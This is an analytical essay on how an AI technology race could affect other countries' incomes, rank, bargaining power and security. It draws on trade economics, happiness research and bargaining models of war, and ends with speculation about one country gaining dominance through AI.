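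They found that an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade lowered the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing by about 0.6 percentage points. Chinese competition explained about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment over the period. Wages fell in the affected places too, and more people claimed unemployment and disability benefits. Many of these workers found no equivalent of the linen industry that Hume expected wool workers to move into. The economists later found that the damage was still visible in 2019, almost a decade after Chinese competition had levelled off.

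These studies don't show that the United States as a whole lost, because a comparison between towns can't detect a benefit that reaches every town equally, such as cheaper televisions. Simon Galle, Andrés Rodríguez-Clare and Moises Yi included such benefits by modeling the whole economy. They found that the average American gained from Chinese competition, though some groups lost up to five times as much as the average person gained. Samuelson would not have thought this settled the matter, because he complained that economists treat a gain as shared when the winners could compensate the losers, even if nobody expects them to.

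Julian di Giovanni, Andrei Levchenko and Jing Zhang tested Samuelson's conjecture about whole countries in *The Global Welfare Impact of China* (2014). Using a model of 75 economies, they estimated that trade with China raised income in the others by about 0.13 percent on average, with small losses for some. They then simulated two kinds of future Chinese growth, one in which productivity rose at the same rate in every industry and one in which it rose fastest in the industries where China was weakest. Most countries gained much more from the second kind, about 0.4 percent on average compared with almost nothing from even growth. Generalising from Samuelson's example would have suggested that the second kind would hurt other countries more.

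The difference is that in Samuelson's model, America has only one trading partner. In reality, many countries are already good at making the things China makes best, such as clothing, so extra supply from China adds little. The goods China was bad at making were scarcer worldwide, so a new supplier of them was more valuable. The effect of a foreign advance on a country therefore depends more on whether it makes the country's exports plentiful in the world and its imports cheaper than on whether the two countries are becoming more alike. This result comes from a simulation, but it suggests that Samuelson's outcome is the exception for most countries.

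### What AI would make cheap

Most technologies lower the price of particular goods, but AI may lower the price of a great deal of human labour, which is what many poor countries have to sell. The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.8 million people in 2024, according to its trade association, and much of their work is answering customers' calls and processing documents. If foreign companies can buy this work from an AI system for less, the Philippines will be in much the same position as Samuelson's America, because the leader will have become better at making what it used to import.

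Suppose that B earns 20 of its income of 100 by doing office work for foreigners, and loses all of this work to the leader's AI. If the workers' next best jobs bring in 12, B loses 8. It ends up poorer unless it saves at least 8 by buying cheaper AI services. If it saves only 3, its income ends up at 95, as in Case 2.

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz think the loss could well be larger. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), they argue that AI could reverse much of what poor countries have gained from world trade over the past half century. They expect AI to reduce the need for labour, which would hurt countries that export clothing or office work, and for natural resources, which would hurt countries that export raw materials. They also expect a few companies in rich countries to take most of the profits, because AI systems are expensive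 to develop but cheap to supply to each additional customer.

The leader's profits affect buyers as well as rivals. Suppose an AI system would save B's hospitals 10 a year. B keeps 1 of that if a single company sells the system and charges 9, and 8 if competition pushes the price down to 2. B gains either way, so the leader's high profits are mostly a withheld benefit. They become part of a real loss if the leader's company has also put B's own software firms out of business, because B then has to import what it used to make.

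Competition seems limited for now, but it could increase quickly. A study by RAND, an American research institute, cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, found that American language models received 93 percent of visits to major American and Chinese chatbot sites in August 2025. China's share had risen from 3 percent to 13 percent within two months of DeepSeek's R1 release, then fallen back to about 6 percent. These figures leave out people who run Chinese models on their own computers.

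A leader can even give away most of its gains unintentionally. Samuelson showed that an invention that lets China make much more clothing can leave the Chinese poorer than before, because the price collapses if buyers don't want much more clothing when it gets cheaper. Something similar could happen on a smaller scale if AI companies all sell nearly identical services and keep cutting their prices, so that most of the benefit goes to their customers, including those in losing countries.

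Countries do not have to build the best models to gain from AI. Microsoft estimates, in figures cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, that 16.3 percent of people in the countries it studied used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore had some of the highest rates, while the United States ranked twenty-fourth. Wide use does not guarantee higher output, but clerks in Singapore may benefit from an American model as much as American clerks do.

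Some countries also sell what the leader needs. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them, and Japan produces roughly 90 percent of some essential chemicals. The American rush to build AI raises demand for these products, which improves the terms of trade of the countries that make them. For these countries, the leader's success works like the improvement in Chinese clothing in Samuelson's first invention. A poor country that sells call-centre work and buys little AI is among the most exposed to harm.

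A bank in Manila might save money by replacing its clerks with an American AI system, even if the clerks cannot find work that pays as well. The economist Thomas Palley similarly argues that outsourcing can be the most profitable choice for a company without maximising national output.

### Poorer, or growing more slowly?

The income gap between two countries can widen while both grow richer, though people often describe a widening gap as though the poorer country were losing income. If a rich country's income rises from 100 to 104 and a poor one's from 10 to 10.2, the poor country is better off than it was. The gap still grows from 90 to 93.8, and the rich country goes from 10 times as rich to about 10.2 times. Whether the poor country's people have grounds to complain about the gap itself depends partly on whether rank matters.

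Most of the projected gaps are differences in how much countries gain. The IMF's *The Global Impact of AI: Mind the Gap* (2025) estimates AI's effect on each country from how much of its work AI could affect, how prepared it is to use AI, and whether it has access to data and technology. In these estimates, AI raises growth in low-income countries, but the effect in advanced economies could be more than twice as large. Better preparation and access would narrow the difference but probably not remove it.

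The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, published in January 2026, compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising nations began to grow much faster than the rest. White House economists ask whether AI could cause a second such divergence, but stress that its effects are uncertain. Their comparison concerns relative growth, but the first divergence showed that slower growth can matter enormously after a century. A country that grows at 1 percent a year becomes 2.7 times as rich in that time, while one that grows at 2 percent becomes 7.2 times as rich.

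An earlier IMF paper, *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (2020), describes how a poor country could become poorer in absolute terms. Cristian Alonso and his colleagues modelled robots that replace labour in a rich country and a poor one. Higher wages give the rich country more reason to use robots, so it gains more. Investors then move capital there, which temporarily reduces the poor country's output. In a second version, robots replace only unskilled workers. The terms of trade of the country with many unskilled workers may then worsen so much that its output falls permanently. These results come from simple models and are not forecasts, but they show that Korinek and Stiglitz's fear is at least coherent.

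The two IMF papers are compatible because they examine different effects. The 2025 paper gives each country a productivity gain based on how its own economy can use AI. The 2020 paper examines what happens when machines compete with a country's main asset, its cheap labour. Today's AI probably affects office workers in rich countries more than farmers in poor ones, which favours the 2025 paper's milder projection. The 2020 paper's harsher projection would become more plausible if robots could sew shirts cheaply.

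The Council on Foreign Relations expects poorer countries to benefit at least indirectly from faster world growth, which is close to Smith's idea that a rich neighbour is a good customer. But it also cites World Bank figures that low-income countries have less than 0.1 percent of the world's shared commercial data centre capacity, compared with 77 percent in high-income countries. Low-income countries may be able to rent computing power abroad, but they will then depend on foreign suppliers and good internet connections.

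Nobody knows how large the leader's own gain will be. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American total factor productivity, which is output for given amounts of labour and capital, by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth. The two estimates measure different things, but the second is clearly far larger. AI could greatly widen income gaps and destroy many foreign jobs if Anthropic is right, but will do little of either over that decade if Acemoglu is.

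Slower growth can be a harm even though income still rises, depending on what we compare it with. Suppose that B's income starts at 100 and would have grown by 3 percent a year without the leader's AI, but grows by only 2 percent with it because foreign companies no longer need B's workers. After ten years B's income is 122 instead of 134. B is richer than before, so it has suffered no harm on the historical account, but on the counterfactual account the technology has left it 12 poorer than it would have been. If B would have grown by only 1 percent without the AI, its income would have reached 110, so the same 2 percent growth would be a benefit of 12, however fast the leader grows.

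Samuelson thought the United States had experienced something like the first of these. American incomes kept rising after 1945 while the country's share of world output fell from almost a half to perhaps a fifth or a quarter, and he suspected that competition from countries that were catching up had slowed its growth. He admitted the evidence was only suggestive. It will be at least as hard to estimate how fast the Philippines would have grown if nobody had automated call-centre work.

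## Is falling in rank a harm in itself?

A country can be overtaken while it grows richer. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that British income per head rose by about 70 percent between 1950 and 1973, but that West Germany and France had both passed Britain by then. Many Britons thought their country was in decline, although they lived far better than their parents had. The same happens in Case 3, where B's income rises from 100 to 110 while B drops from second place to tenth.

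### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), where he tried to explain why economic growth so often disappoints people. He never defined the term neatly, but Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, takes him to mean scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed. Growth can give every family a washing machine but not a house on an unspoilt stretch of coast. Those houses go to the highest bidders, so a family can lose its chance of one by getting richer more slowly than everybody else.

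Most philosophers now use a definition from Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, which Brighouse summarised in a blog post, *More on Positional Goods* (2004). They call a good positional if its absolute value to its holder depends on the holder's place in the distribution of that good. A degree, for example, is worth less in the job market when most other applicants have one too. This definition and Hirsch's often describe different parts of the same contest. Good jobs are positional for Hirsch because they are scarce, and education is positional for Brighouse and Swift because people use it to compete for those jobs.

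Goods can be positional to different degrees. Being first is positional by nature, because only one country can be the first to land people on the moon. Education is positional when people compete for jobs. If ten people apply for three good jobs and all ten take another degree, there are still only three jobs, though the applicants may have learned something useful. A cure for a disease is hardly positional, since a patient who can walk again doesn't lose the use of her legs when her neighbour recovers too. Brighouse and Swift call health a "latent" positional good, because healthy people compete better for jobs, but that is rarely the main reason anyone wants to be well.

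AI offers countries goods of all these kinds.

| What a country may gain from AI | How positional it is | If other countries gain it too |
|---|---|---|
| The best model, or the credit for being first | By nature | The gain disappears |
| Export markets, star researchers, influence over standards, military strength | Through competition | Much of the gain may disappear |
| Medicines, cheaper services, better weather forecasts | Hardly | The gain remains |

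Some gains belong in more than one row. An AI tutor that teaches B's children to read gives them something they would value even if B were the only country. It also makes B's future workers more attractive to foreign investors, and that advantage shrinks if every other country uses the same tutor.

Hirsch's idea explains how a country that grows richer can still lose something it had. Suppose ten outstanding AI researchers work for whoever pays most. Before the race, B can offer each $1 million a year and its rivals $800,000, so B employs all ten. Afterwards, B can offer $1.1 million but its rivals can offer $1.5 million, so the researchers leave. The supply of AI chips is also limited in the short run, because new factories take years to build. However, if B's income of 110 already reflects the loss of the researchers, we shouldn't count that loss again as a loss of rank.

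### Does it hurt to earn less than others?

There is fairly good evidence that people mind earning less than those around them. In *Neighbors as Negatives*, Luttmer (2005) used a survey that followed couples between 1987 and 1994, with nearly 9,000 Americans rating their happiness from 1 to 7. He compared their answers with average earnings in their local area and found that, among people with the same income, those with better-paid neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings was associated with about the same drop in happiness as an equal fall in a person's own income. The link was stronger for people who often socialised with their neighbours, which suggests that comparison was at least part of the reason.

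Richer neighbours help to pay for public services, and their success may make other people more hopeful about their own prospects, but they can also push up the cost of living. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) tried to separate these effects using American data from Gallup. It found that high incomes close by went with greater wellbeing, while high incomes in the wider region went with less. So even among individuals, the effect of other people's wealth depends on who those people are and what they do with it.

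*Inequality at Work* (Card, Mas and colleagues, 2011) provides better evidence of cause and effect because it reports an experiment. In 2008 a Californian newspaper put the pay of every state employee online. The economists emailed a random selection of employees at three University of California campuses about the website, and surveyed everyone at those campuses a few days later. The email raised the share of people who had used the site from 19 percent to almost 50 percent.

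Their main results cover 6,411 people. Among those paid less than the median for their department and type of job, the email lowered satisfaction by a tenth of a standard deviation and raised the share who said they were very likely to look for another job by 4.3 percentage points, a relative increase of about a fifth. It did not make the better paid more satisfied. Rank mattered more than the size of the pay gap, and most of the effect came from the lowest-paid quarter. These figures include people who ignored the email, so the effect on those who looked up salaries because of it could be up to 3.6 times as large. Only a little over 20 percent of employees answered the survey, but the economists found no sign that this explained the results.

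Card and colleagues found evidence against the idea that workers who discover their colleagues earn more take it as good news about what they could earn later.

Even so, the experiment doesn't show that a low rank is bad in itself. The email changed nobody's pay or rank. The badly paid employees who never received it ranked just as low as those who did, but they were more satisfied, so the drop in satisfaction came from finding out. Anyone who thinks that low rank is bad in itself must say that the uninformed employees were equally badly off in this respect without knowing it. The satisfaction score also included a question about whether pay was set fairly, so some of the drop may reflect a sense of injustice rather than a dislike of being near the bottom.

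### From colleagues to countries

We can learn little about countries from these findings. A lower rank can make B unhappy only by making its people unhappy, and people seem to compare themselves mostly with those nearby. At the one campus where Card and colleagues asked, 87 percent of the people who visited the website because of the email looked up colleagues in their own department, while only about a quarter looked up people at other campuses. But professors seemed to care more than other staff about pay across the whole campus. B's AI engineers may likewise care a good deal about what their counterparts in the leading country earn, though most of B's nurses and bus drivers probably don't.

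The longest-running debate about whole countries began in 1974, when the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that rich people were happier than poor people in the same country, but that countries did not seem to become happier as they grew richer. In *The Easterlin Paradox* (2020), he and Kelsey O'Connor attribute this to social comparison. When everyone's income rises, the people we compare ourselves with get richer too, so we feel no better off.

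Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, disagreed. They found that richer countries were happier, that happiness tended to rise with growth, and that comparison with others mattered less than Easterlin thought. Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers (2010), in *Subjective Well-Being, Income, Economic Development and Growth*, set out the reasoning in an equation, which is roughly

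satisfaction = constant + *a* × ln(own income) + *r* × ln(own income ÷ national average).

Here *a* measures the effect of absolute income and *r* the effect of relative income. Everyone in a country faces the same national average, so differences in satisfaction between its rich and poor reflect *a* + *r*. When we compare whole countries, the typical person's income is close to the national average, so the last term is close to zero and differences between countries reflect *a* alone. If *r* is large, satisfaction should rise much more steeply with income within countries than between them.

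Falling in rank doesn't seem to be a harm in itself. Sacks and colleagues found that a doubling of income goes with a rise in satisfaction of roughly 0.2 to 0.35 standard deviations within countries and 0.2 to 0.3 between them. They concluded that relative income plays at most a minor role. That seems slightly too strong, because if the true figures are 0.35 within countries and 0.2 between them, relative income explains about two-fifths of the rise within countries.

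The equation also omits the comparison that matters most for a technology race, between a country's income and the world average. If people make this comparison, those in rich countries would be more satisfied because their country is ahead, as well as because of their own incomes. The world average is the same for every country in a given year, so the test could not separate these two effects, as Sacks and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing fast-growing countries with slow-growing ones over the same period has the same weakness. Long records of single countries are more useful. In eight of nine European countries with data from the 1970s to 2007, satisfaction rose with income, most steeply in Ireland. But Ireland also overtook much of Europe in those years, so its people may have enjoyed their country's higher rank as well as their higher incomes.

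Easterlin and O'Connor reply that their critics confuse short-term swings with long-run trends. In a 2026 review, O'Connor still finds no meaningful link between long-run growth and happiness. Brookings' *Debunking the Easterlin Paradox Again* concedes that some data are noisy, but denies that they prove growth does nothing for life satisfaction.

Neither side gives B's people much reason to mind being tenth. If Stevenson and Wolfers are right, the rise from 100 to 110 made them more satisfied, and nobody has shown that foreign incomes reduced that gain. If Easterlin is right, the rise did them little lasting good, but mainly because their compatriots got richer too, not because foreigners did.

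Sport may be the closest thing to a direct test, since a country can win or lose in public while hardly anyone's income changes. Georgios Kavetsos and Stefan Szymanski found in *National Well-Being and International Sports Events* (2010) that hosting a big football tournament made Europeans happier, but that their national team's success had no statistically significant effect. However, a country that loses a technology race could stay behind for much longer than one that loses a tournament, and people may care about it more.

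### What states do when they lose status

Governments behave as though rank matters. Jonathan Renshon's *Status Deficits and War* (2016) measured states' status by their diplomatic ties and compared it with their material power. States that got less recognition than their power suggested were more likely to start wars and smaller military disputes. Those that started conflicts, especially those that won, tended to gain status over the next five to ten years.

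In *Humiliation and Third-Party Aggression* (2017), Joslyn Barnhart found that great powers that had lost territory against their will were more likely to use force later against countries that had nothing to do with the loss. Germany took Alsace and part of Lorraine from France in 1871, for example, and France occupied Tunisia ten years later.

This research shows how governments act after losing status, but it doesn't show that their citizens are worse off. A government may value prestige more than its people do, or may find that talk of humiliation wins votes. The most obvious victims in 1881 were the Tunisians. Renshon's results also may not apply to Case 3, because he measured the gap between a state's power and its recognition, and B's relative power falls along with its rank. If other countries keep treating B as they did before, B will get more recognition than its power would suggest.

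Losing a lead can also prompt a useful response. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, no American lost any income, but many were alarmed. Within a year the United States had founded NASA and was spending much more on science education.

### Would B gain if the others became poorer?

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed the levelling-down objection to the view that equality is good in itself. If that view is right, a disaster that made the rich as poor as everyone else would be an improvement in one respect, even though nobody gained from it. Many philosophers think this shows that equality is not good in itself.

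A similar objection applies to rank. Suppose earthquakes wipe out the recent gains of the eight countries that overtook B. B is second again, and its income is still 110. If dropping to tenth place harmed B in itself, the earthquakes must have benefited it. If second place were worth 3 units of income to B's people, they would have a self-interested reason to pay up to 3 for the earthquakes. But their wages, homes and hospitals are the same as the day before, so it is hard to believe that the earthquakes made anyone's life go better. Some people will accept these implications, and one can coherently want one's country to be ahead for its own sake.

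In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Larry Temkin defends equality against the original objection by arguing that an outcome can be worse in some respect even if it is worse for nobody. For example, we may think it bad if the wicked fare better than the good, whether or not anyone suffers as a result. This is a reasonable defence of equality, but it doesn't support the claim that a lower rank harms B, because a harm has to be worse for someone.

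Brighouse and Swift offer a more practical reply, arguing that taking a positional good from those at the top benefits those below in absolute terms, because their own share becomes worth more. Devon Cass describes how philosophers use this argument to answer critics of equality who care only about how well off people are in absolute terms. In *Priority and Position*, Christopher Freiman calls it the strongest available case for equality, though he also criticises it.

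Tyssedal thinks the argument fails. In his example, the three best-educated people out of ten get the only attractive jobs. If we reduce their education but they remain the top three, they still get the jobs. If we reduce everyone's education to the level of the least educated, employers have to choose some other way, and there are still only three jobs. The seven who missed out might do better under the new method, but they might not.

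This is convincing for jobs but less so for a lawsuit, one of Brighouse and Swift's own examples. If your opponent loses his expensive lawyer, your chances improve even if you are still the weaker side. Much of what countries want from each other depends on relative strength in this gradual way, so weakening the leader could sometimes benefit B.

### What rank controls

The best reason for B to care about its rank is that rank affects other things it wants, such as bargaining power. Suppose the leader and B can make a deal worth 20 to them together, and each would get 4 without it. The deal adds 12, and if they split that equally, each ends up with 10. Then suppose new technology lets the leader get 10 without B. The deal now adds only 6, so the leader ends up with 13 and B with 7, which is 3 less than before even though nothing has changed within B.

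However, B lost the 3 because the leader had a better alternative, not because of how many countries were ahead of B. If other countries also grow richer, B may find better partners among them. Suppose this raises what B could get without the leader from 4 to 8. The deal then adds only 2, and B ends up with 9. So B might be better off ranked tenth among many rich countries than second to one that is far richer than the rest.

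Rank can also give a country influence over international decisions. Voting power in the International Monetary Fund, for instance, depends partly on the relative size of members' economies. A reform that took effect in 2016 made China the third-largest shareholder and reduced the shares of Britain and France, though both were much richer than a generation earlier. They lost some influence over whom the fund lends to and on what terms because other countries had grown faster.

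The same could happen with technical standards for AI. If the leader writes them to suit its own companies, B's companies may have to redesign their products. If that costs B 3 a year, its income falls from 110 to 107. This is a harm compared with having an equal say, but B still has more than the 100 it started with. Adding a further loss for the rank that led to this cost would be double counting.

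B's security is harder to include in this kind of calculation. If its rivals' forces have outgrown its own and it can no longer deter an attack, an income of 110 is worth less to its people because somebody else may be able to take it.

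## When does a lead give the winner power to coerce?

A technical lead gives coercive power only if the leader can use it to make other countries worse off and they believe it would. Finland's Nokia was the world's biggest maker of mobile phones around 2000, but no country gave up territory or money out of fear of Finland. A lead can leave the loser slightly poorer or nearly helpless, depending on what the leader could do with it in a war.

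### Why states mind when others gain more

In the 1980s, international relations scholars argued about whether governments care more about how much they gain or about whether others gain more. Liberal institutionalists thought that governments mostly want to do well for themselves and that international institutions can help them cooperate. Realists stressed that states must protect themselves because no world government will do it for them. Grieco (1988) argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* that the institutionalists had misunderstood how much this discourages cooperation. In a passage quoted by the political scientist Lieshout, he wrote that a state will decline or leave an arrangement that brings it "large absolute gains" if it believes its partners are gaining more. On this view, B might refuse a deal that raised its income from 100 to 110 because the same deal raised the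 leader's to 130.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, argued that this worry matters much less when more than two states are competing. Suppose ten countries each want to be ahead of the others, and a deal would give the leader 12 and country B 8. B loses 4 relative to the leader but gains 8 relative to each of the eight countries outside the deal. Snidal accepted that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two rivals, and that they may affect who cooperates with whom when a few states matter far more than the rest, which is roughly the position of the United States and China in AI.

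Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) explains both sides' predictions without assuming that governments want different things. In its model, two states care only about their own welfare, but the one that gains more from cooperating may later be able to attack the other. If the gains from an attack would exceed the losses from fighting, the states refuse deals that favour the other side. If the losses would be greater, the same states accept the same deals. Economists similarly attribute a monopolist's high prices to its having fewer rivals, not to greater greed.

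If Powell is right, a country can have good reason to worry about being overtaken even if it doesn't care about rank. It can also ignore the leader's greater wealth if nobody could gain by using that wealth against it. For example, German growth threatened Belgium in 1913, but today it mostly benefits Belgium economically.

### What B can get without fighting

Some things countries want are fixed in quantity. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) argues that if China keeps land that India also claims, India goes without it, even if relations between them improve. How countries divide such things depends partly on what each could expect from a war.

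Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) set out what is now the standard model. Suppose the leader and B have to divide 100. If they fight, the winner gets everything, but each side loses 10 from the fighting. If B has an even chance of winning, it can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from a war, so it will reject any offer below 40. The leader can also expect 40, so B cannot get more than 60. Both sides prefer any split between these limits to fighting, and the range is 20 wide because a war would destroy 20 in total.

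Now suppose the leader's new technology cuts B's chance of winning to 0.1. A war is then worth 10 − 10 = 0 to B and 90 − 10 = 80 to the leader, so B can get between 0 and 20 in a settlement. If the two sides always settle at the midpoint, B's share falls from 50 to 10 without a war.

| B's chance of winning | Total to divide | What B can get without a war | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 40 to 60 | 50 |
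| 0.3 | 100 | 20 to 40 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0 to 20 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 40 to 60 | 50 |

With the same war costs, the total would have to grow to 500 for B's midpoint to return to 50. A technology that doubled the total but left B with one chance in ten would give B 20, down from 50. B is harmed on both the historical and the counterfactual account. This is not a market harm, because B has lost no customers and no price has changed.

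The midpoint can overstate the value of a small military lead, which may give the leader no power to coerce. Powell (1996) argues that the risk of war depends on the gap between the existing division and the distribution of power. If the leader already has 50 in peacetime, it gains from a war only if it expects to win more than 60 before costs of 10, which requires B's chance of winning to be below 0.4. If B's chance is 0.45, a war would bring the leader 55 − 10 = 45, less than it already has, so B can treat the threat as a bluff.

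The leader's losses in a war matter as much as its odds of winning. If the leader would lose 50 by fighting, even certain victory would leave it with 50, which is what it had before. B can therefore protect itself even with no hope of winning, if it can make the leader's losses large enough.

A lead that grows too fast can also cause a war. Powell (2006) shows that bargaining may break down when there is a large, rapid shift in power. Suppose the leader and B divide 100 every year for ten years, and B expects to get 50 this year but only 10 in each of the other nine, or 140 in all. If B went to war now, it would have an even chance of getting the whole 1,000, which is worth 500. Even if B lost 300 in the fighting, it could expect 200, so it would rather fight. The leader could offer B the entire 100 this year, but that would raise B's total only to 190. The leader could also promise to keep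 giving B 50 a year, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it had pulled ahead.

The model assumes that the winner of a war can seize everything. That is roughly right for land, oil and trade privileges, but an invader can't easily seize what B's surgeons and programmers know. So the 100 should stand for whatever the two countries could take from each other by force, which may be only a small part of B's income.

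### Outgrowing everyone else

A leader might become much stronger than other countries without attacking any of them. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he describes as speculative, Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by growing faster. He starts from the idea that growth would speed up once AI could do nearly all human work, though he notes that most economists do not expect this to happen to any significant degree. A country today cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers, because children take a long time to grow up. If AI systems and robots did the work, it could spend its output on more of them, which would produce more output, and so on.

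If two economies grow at the same steady percentage rate, their relative sizes never change. In Davidson's equation, the growth rate instead rises with the size of the economy:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is an economy's starting output, *t* is the time in years, and *k* sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Suppose the leader starts with an output of 60, B starts with 40, there are no other countries, and *k* is 0.0001. At first, the leader grows by 0.6 percent a year and B by 0.4 percent.

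| Year | Leader's output | B's output | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| 100 | 150 | 67 | 31% |
| 150 | 600 | 100 | 14% |
| 160 | 1,500 | 111 | 7% |

By year 160, B's output has nearly tripled, but its share has fallen from 40 percent to 7 percent. The equation makes the leader's output infinite in year 167, which is impossible, so it is useful only as a rough description of the earlier years.

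Whether this growth harms B depends on how much worse B's chances in a war become. Suppose B's chance of winning was 40 percent at the start, so the midpoint of its bargain was 40. By year 160 there is 1,611 to divide, and B still gets at least 40 if its chance stays above about 2.5 percent. If its chance falls only as far as its share of total output, about 7 percent, the midpoint is 111, exactly what B produces. But an economy more than thirteen times as large as B's could probably build enough weapons to push B's chance well below 7 percent, unless something other than size protected B.

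Trade weakens Davidson's argument, because countries that trade with each other grow more as a single economy would. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries while they kept trading among themselves, their bloc would start three times as large and would outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before this kind of growth can make it dominant. Davidson thinks a lead in AI might give a country that share. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. Multiplying 25 percent by eight would give more than 100 percent, so he presumably multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

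No country makes everything it needs. To make the most advanced chips alone, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows. But Davidson thinks a leader might still be willing to give up trade. If a sudden end to trade cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level, the leader would keep its share of world output, and its economy would soon recover if it later doubled every year. The leader might not have to stop trading at all, because threatening to stop could win it terms that kept it ahead.

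He takes diffusion, the spread of technology from the leader to others, more seriously. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting what others had invented. Rivals can copy models' outputs, or buy one of the leader's robots and take it apart. The leader's own companies would also want to sell abroad, because AI is worth most alongside workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are in other countries. For example, American AI might show German workers how to build better robots in German factories, and those robots would then be in Germany.

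Davidson concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. Its government would have to forbid sales that its companies wanted to make, accepting a lower national income in return for a larger share of world income. He doubts that Americans would do this to other democracies. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would do it to authoritarian countries by extending their controls on AI chips, or that a small group would do it after seizing power in a coup.

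If he is right, a leader that outgrew everyone else would have given up income to make them less secure, so it could not call their loss of security a side effect of its success. But diffusion might be slower than he expects. If one country's AI did a century of research in a year, foreign engineers taking apart its products at human speed would be studying machines that were already obsolete. They could keep up only if they had AI that was nearly as good.

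A leader might also make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system could keep its advantage even after others had copied all its technology. Nozick's objection to seizing the only water hole would apply to such a claim.

### From better AI to military dominance

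Some people expect a faster route to dominance, a view that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. On this view, once AI systems can do AI research, each improvement will help produce the next, so even a small lead could widen until nobody could catch up. The leader would then use its AI to design and mass-produce weapons. Proponents mention drone swarms, defences that could stop a nuclear attack, and cyberattacks that could disable a rival's forces before they responded. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents.

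In the bargaining model, such weapons would have to keep the leader's own losses low as well as make victory likely. A country with nuclear weapons can make victory ruinous for the leader even if only a few of them survive. Suppose that a hundred of B's warheads survive a surprise attack, and that the leader's defences have a 95 percent chance of stopping each one. On average five would get through, and the chance of stopping all hundred is about 0.6 percent. To raise that chance to 90 percent, the leader would need defences that stopped each warhead 99.9 percent of the time, and it could hardly test them under realistic conditions.

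Analysts disagree about whether AI could overcome this problem (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Some worry that it could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving few warheads to intercept. Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat such attempts, and that even an AI far more intelligent than people would struggle to overcome them. His view seems more likely to be right in the near future, because a country can add decoys and warheads faster than its rival can perfect a defence, but nobody can be confident about weapons that haven't been invented yet.

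Nuclear weapons protect a country better against conquest than against smaller demands. If the leader demanded 15 of B's income, as in Case 4, and threatened to shut down B's power grid otherwise, B's government would be unlikely to start a nuclear war in response. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so they depend on an ally's promise to fight for them.

Converting software into weapons also takes time. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied earlier technologies with many uses and think it unlikely that any country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites their work and adds that slow progress in robotics may hold back the mass production of weapons. On this view, a country with the second-best AI but ten times as many drones might well win a war.

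### How far ahead, and for how long?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the size of the lead matters more than who is first. For example, a country whose AI had reached level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. They think a large lead would be hard to get, partly because advancing the frontier may take more resources than catching up with it.

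Open models, which anyone can download, limit how long a lead can last because they are available even to countries with no AI laboratory. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones, with lags of 5 to 22 months on different tests. In 2025 it put the average lag at around three months, using its own index of capabilities. The two estimates used different methods, so they don't show that the gap narrowed by nine months. They also measure how capable a model is, not how much work a country can get out of it, which depends on how many copies its chips can run. Companies could also stop publishing open models.

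The value of a few months' lead depends on how fast research is moving. Rendall and colleagues cite a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress, which is longer than the American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted.

Rivals can also steal a model. Security specialists rate how well a company protects its models on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means it could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and quick fixes are very unlikely to get them to 4. A thief would still need the skill and computing power to use and improve the stolen model. AI may also help companies defend themselves, so theft could become harder as leads become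 more valuable.

A country that cannot catch up might try to slow the leader down. AI needs chips, electricity and water in large, fixed sites, and *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes how a rival could attack each of these supplies. It mentions that Iran has already targeted data centres with drones. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of such attacks could deter states from trying to build superintelligent AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

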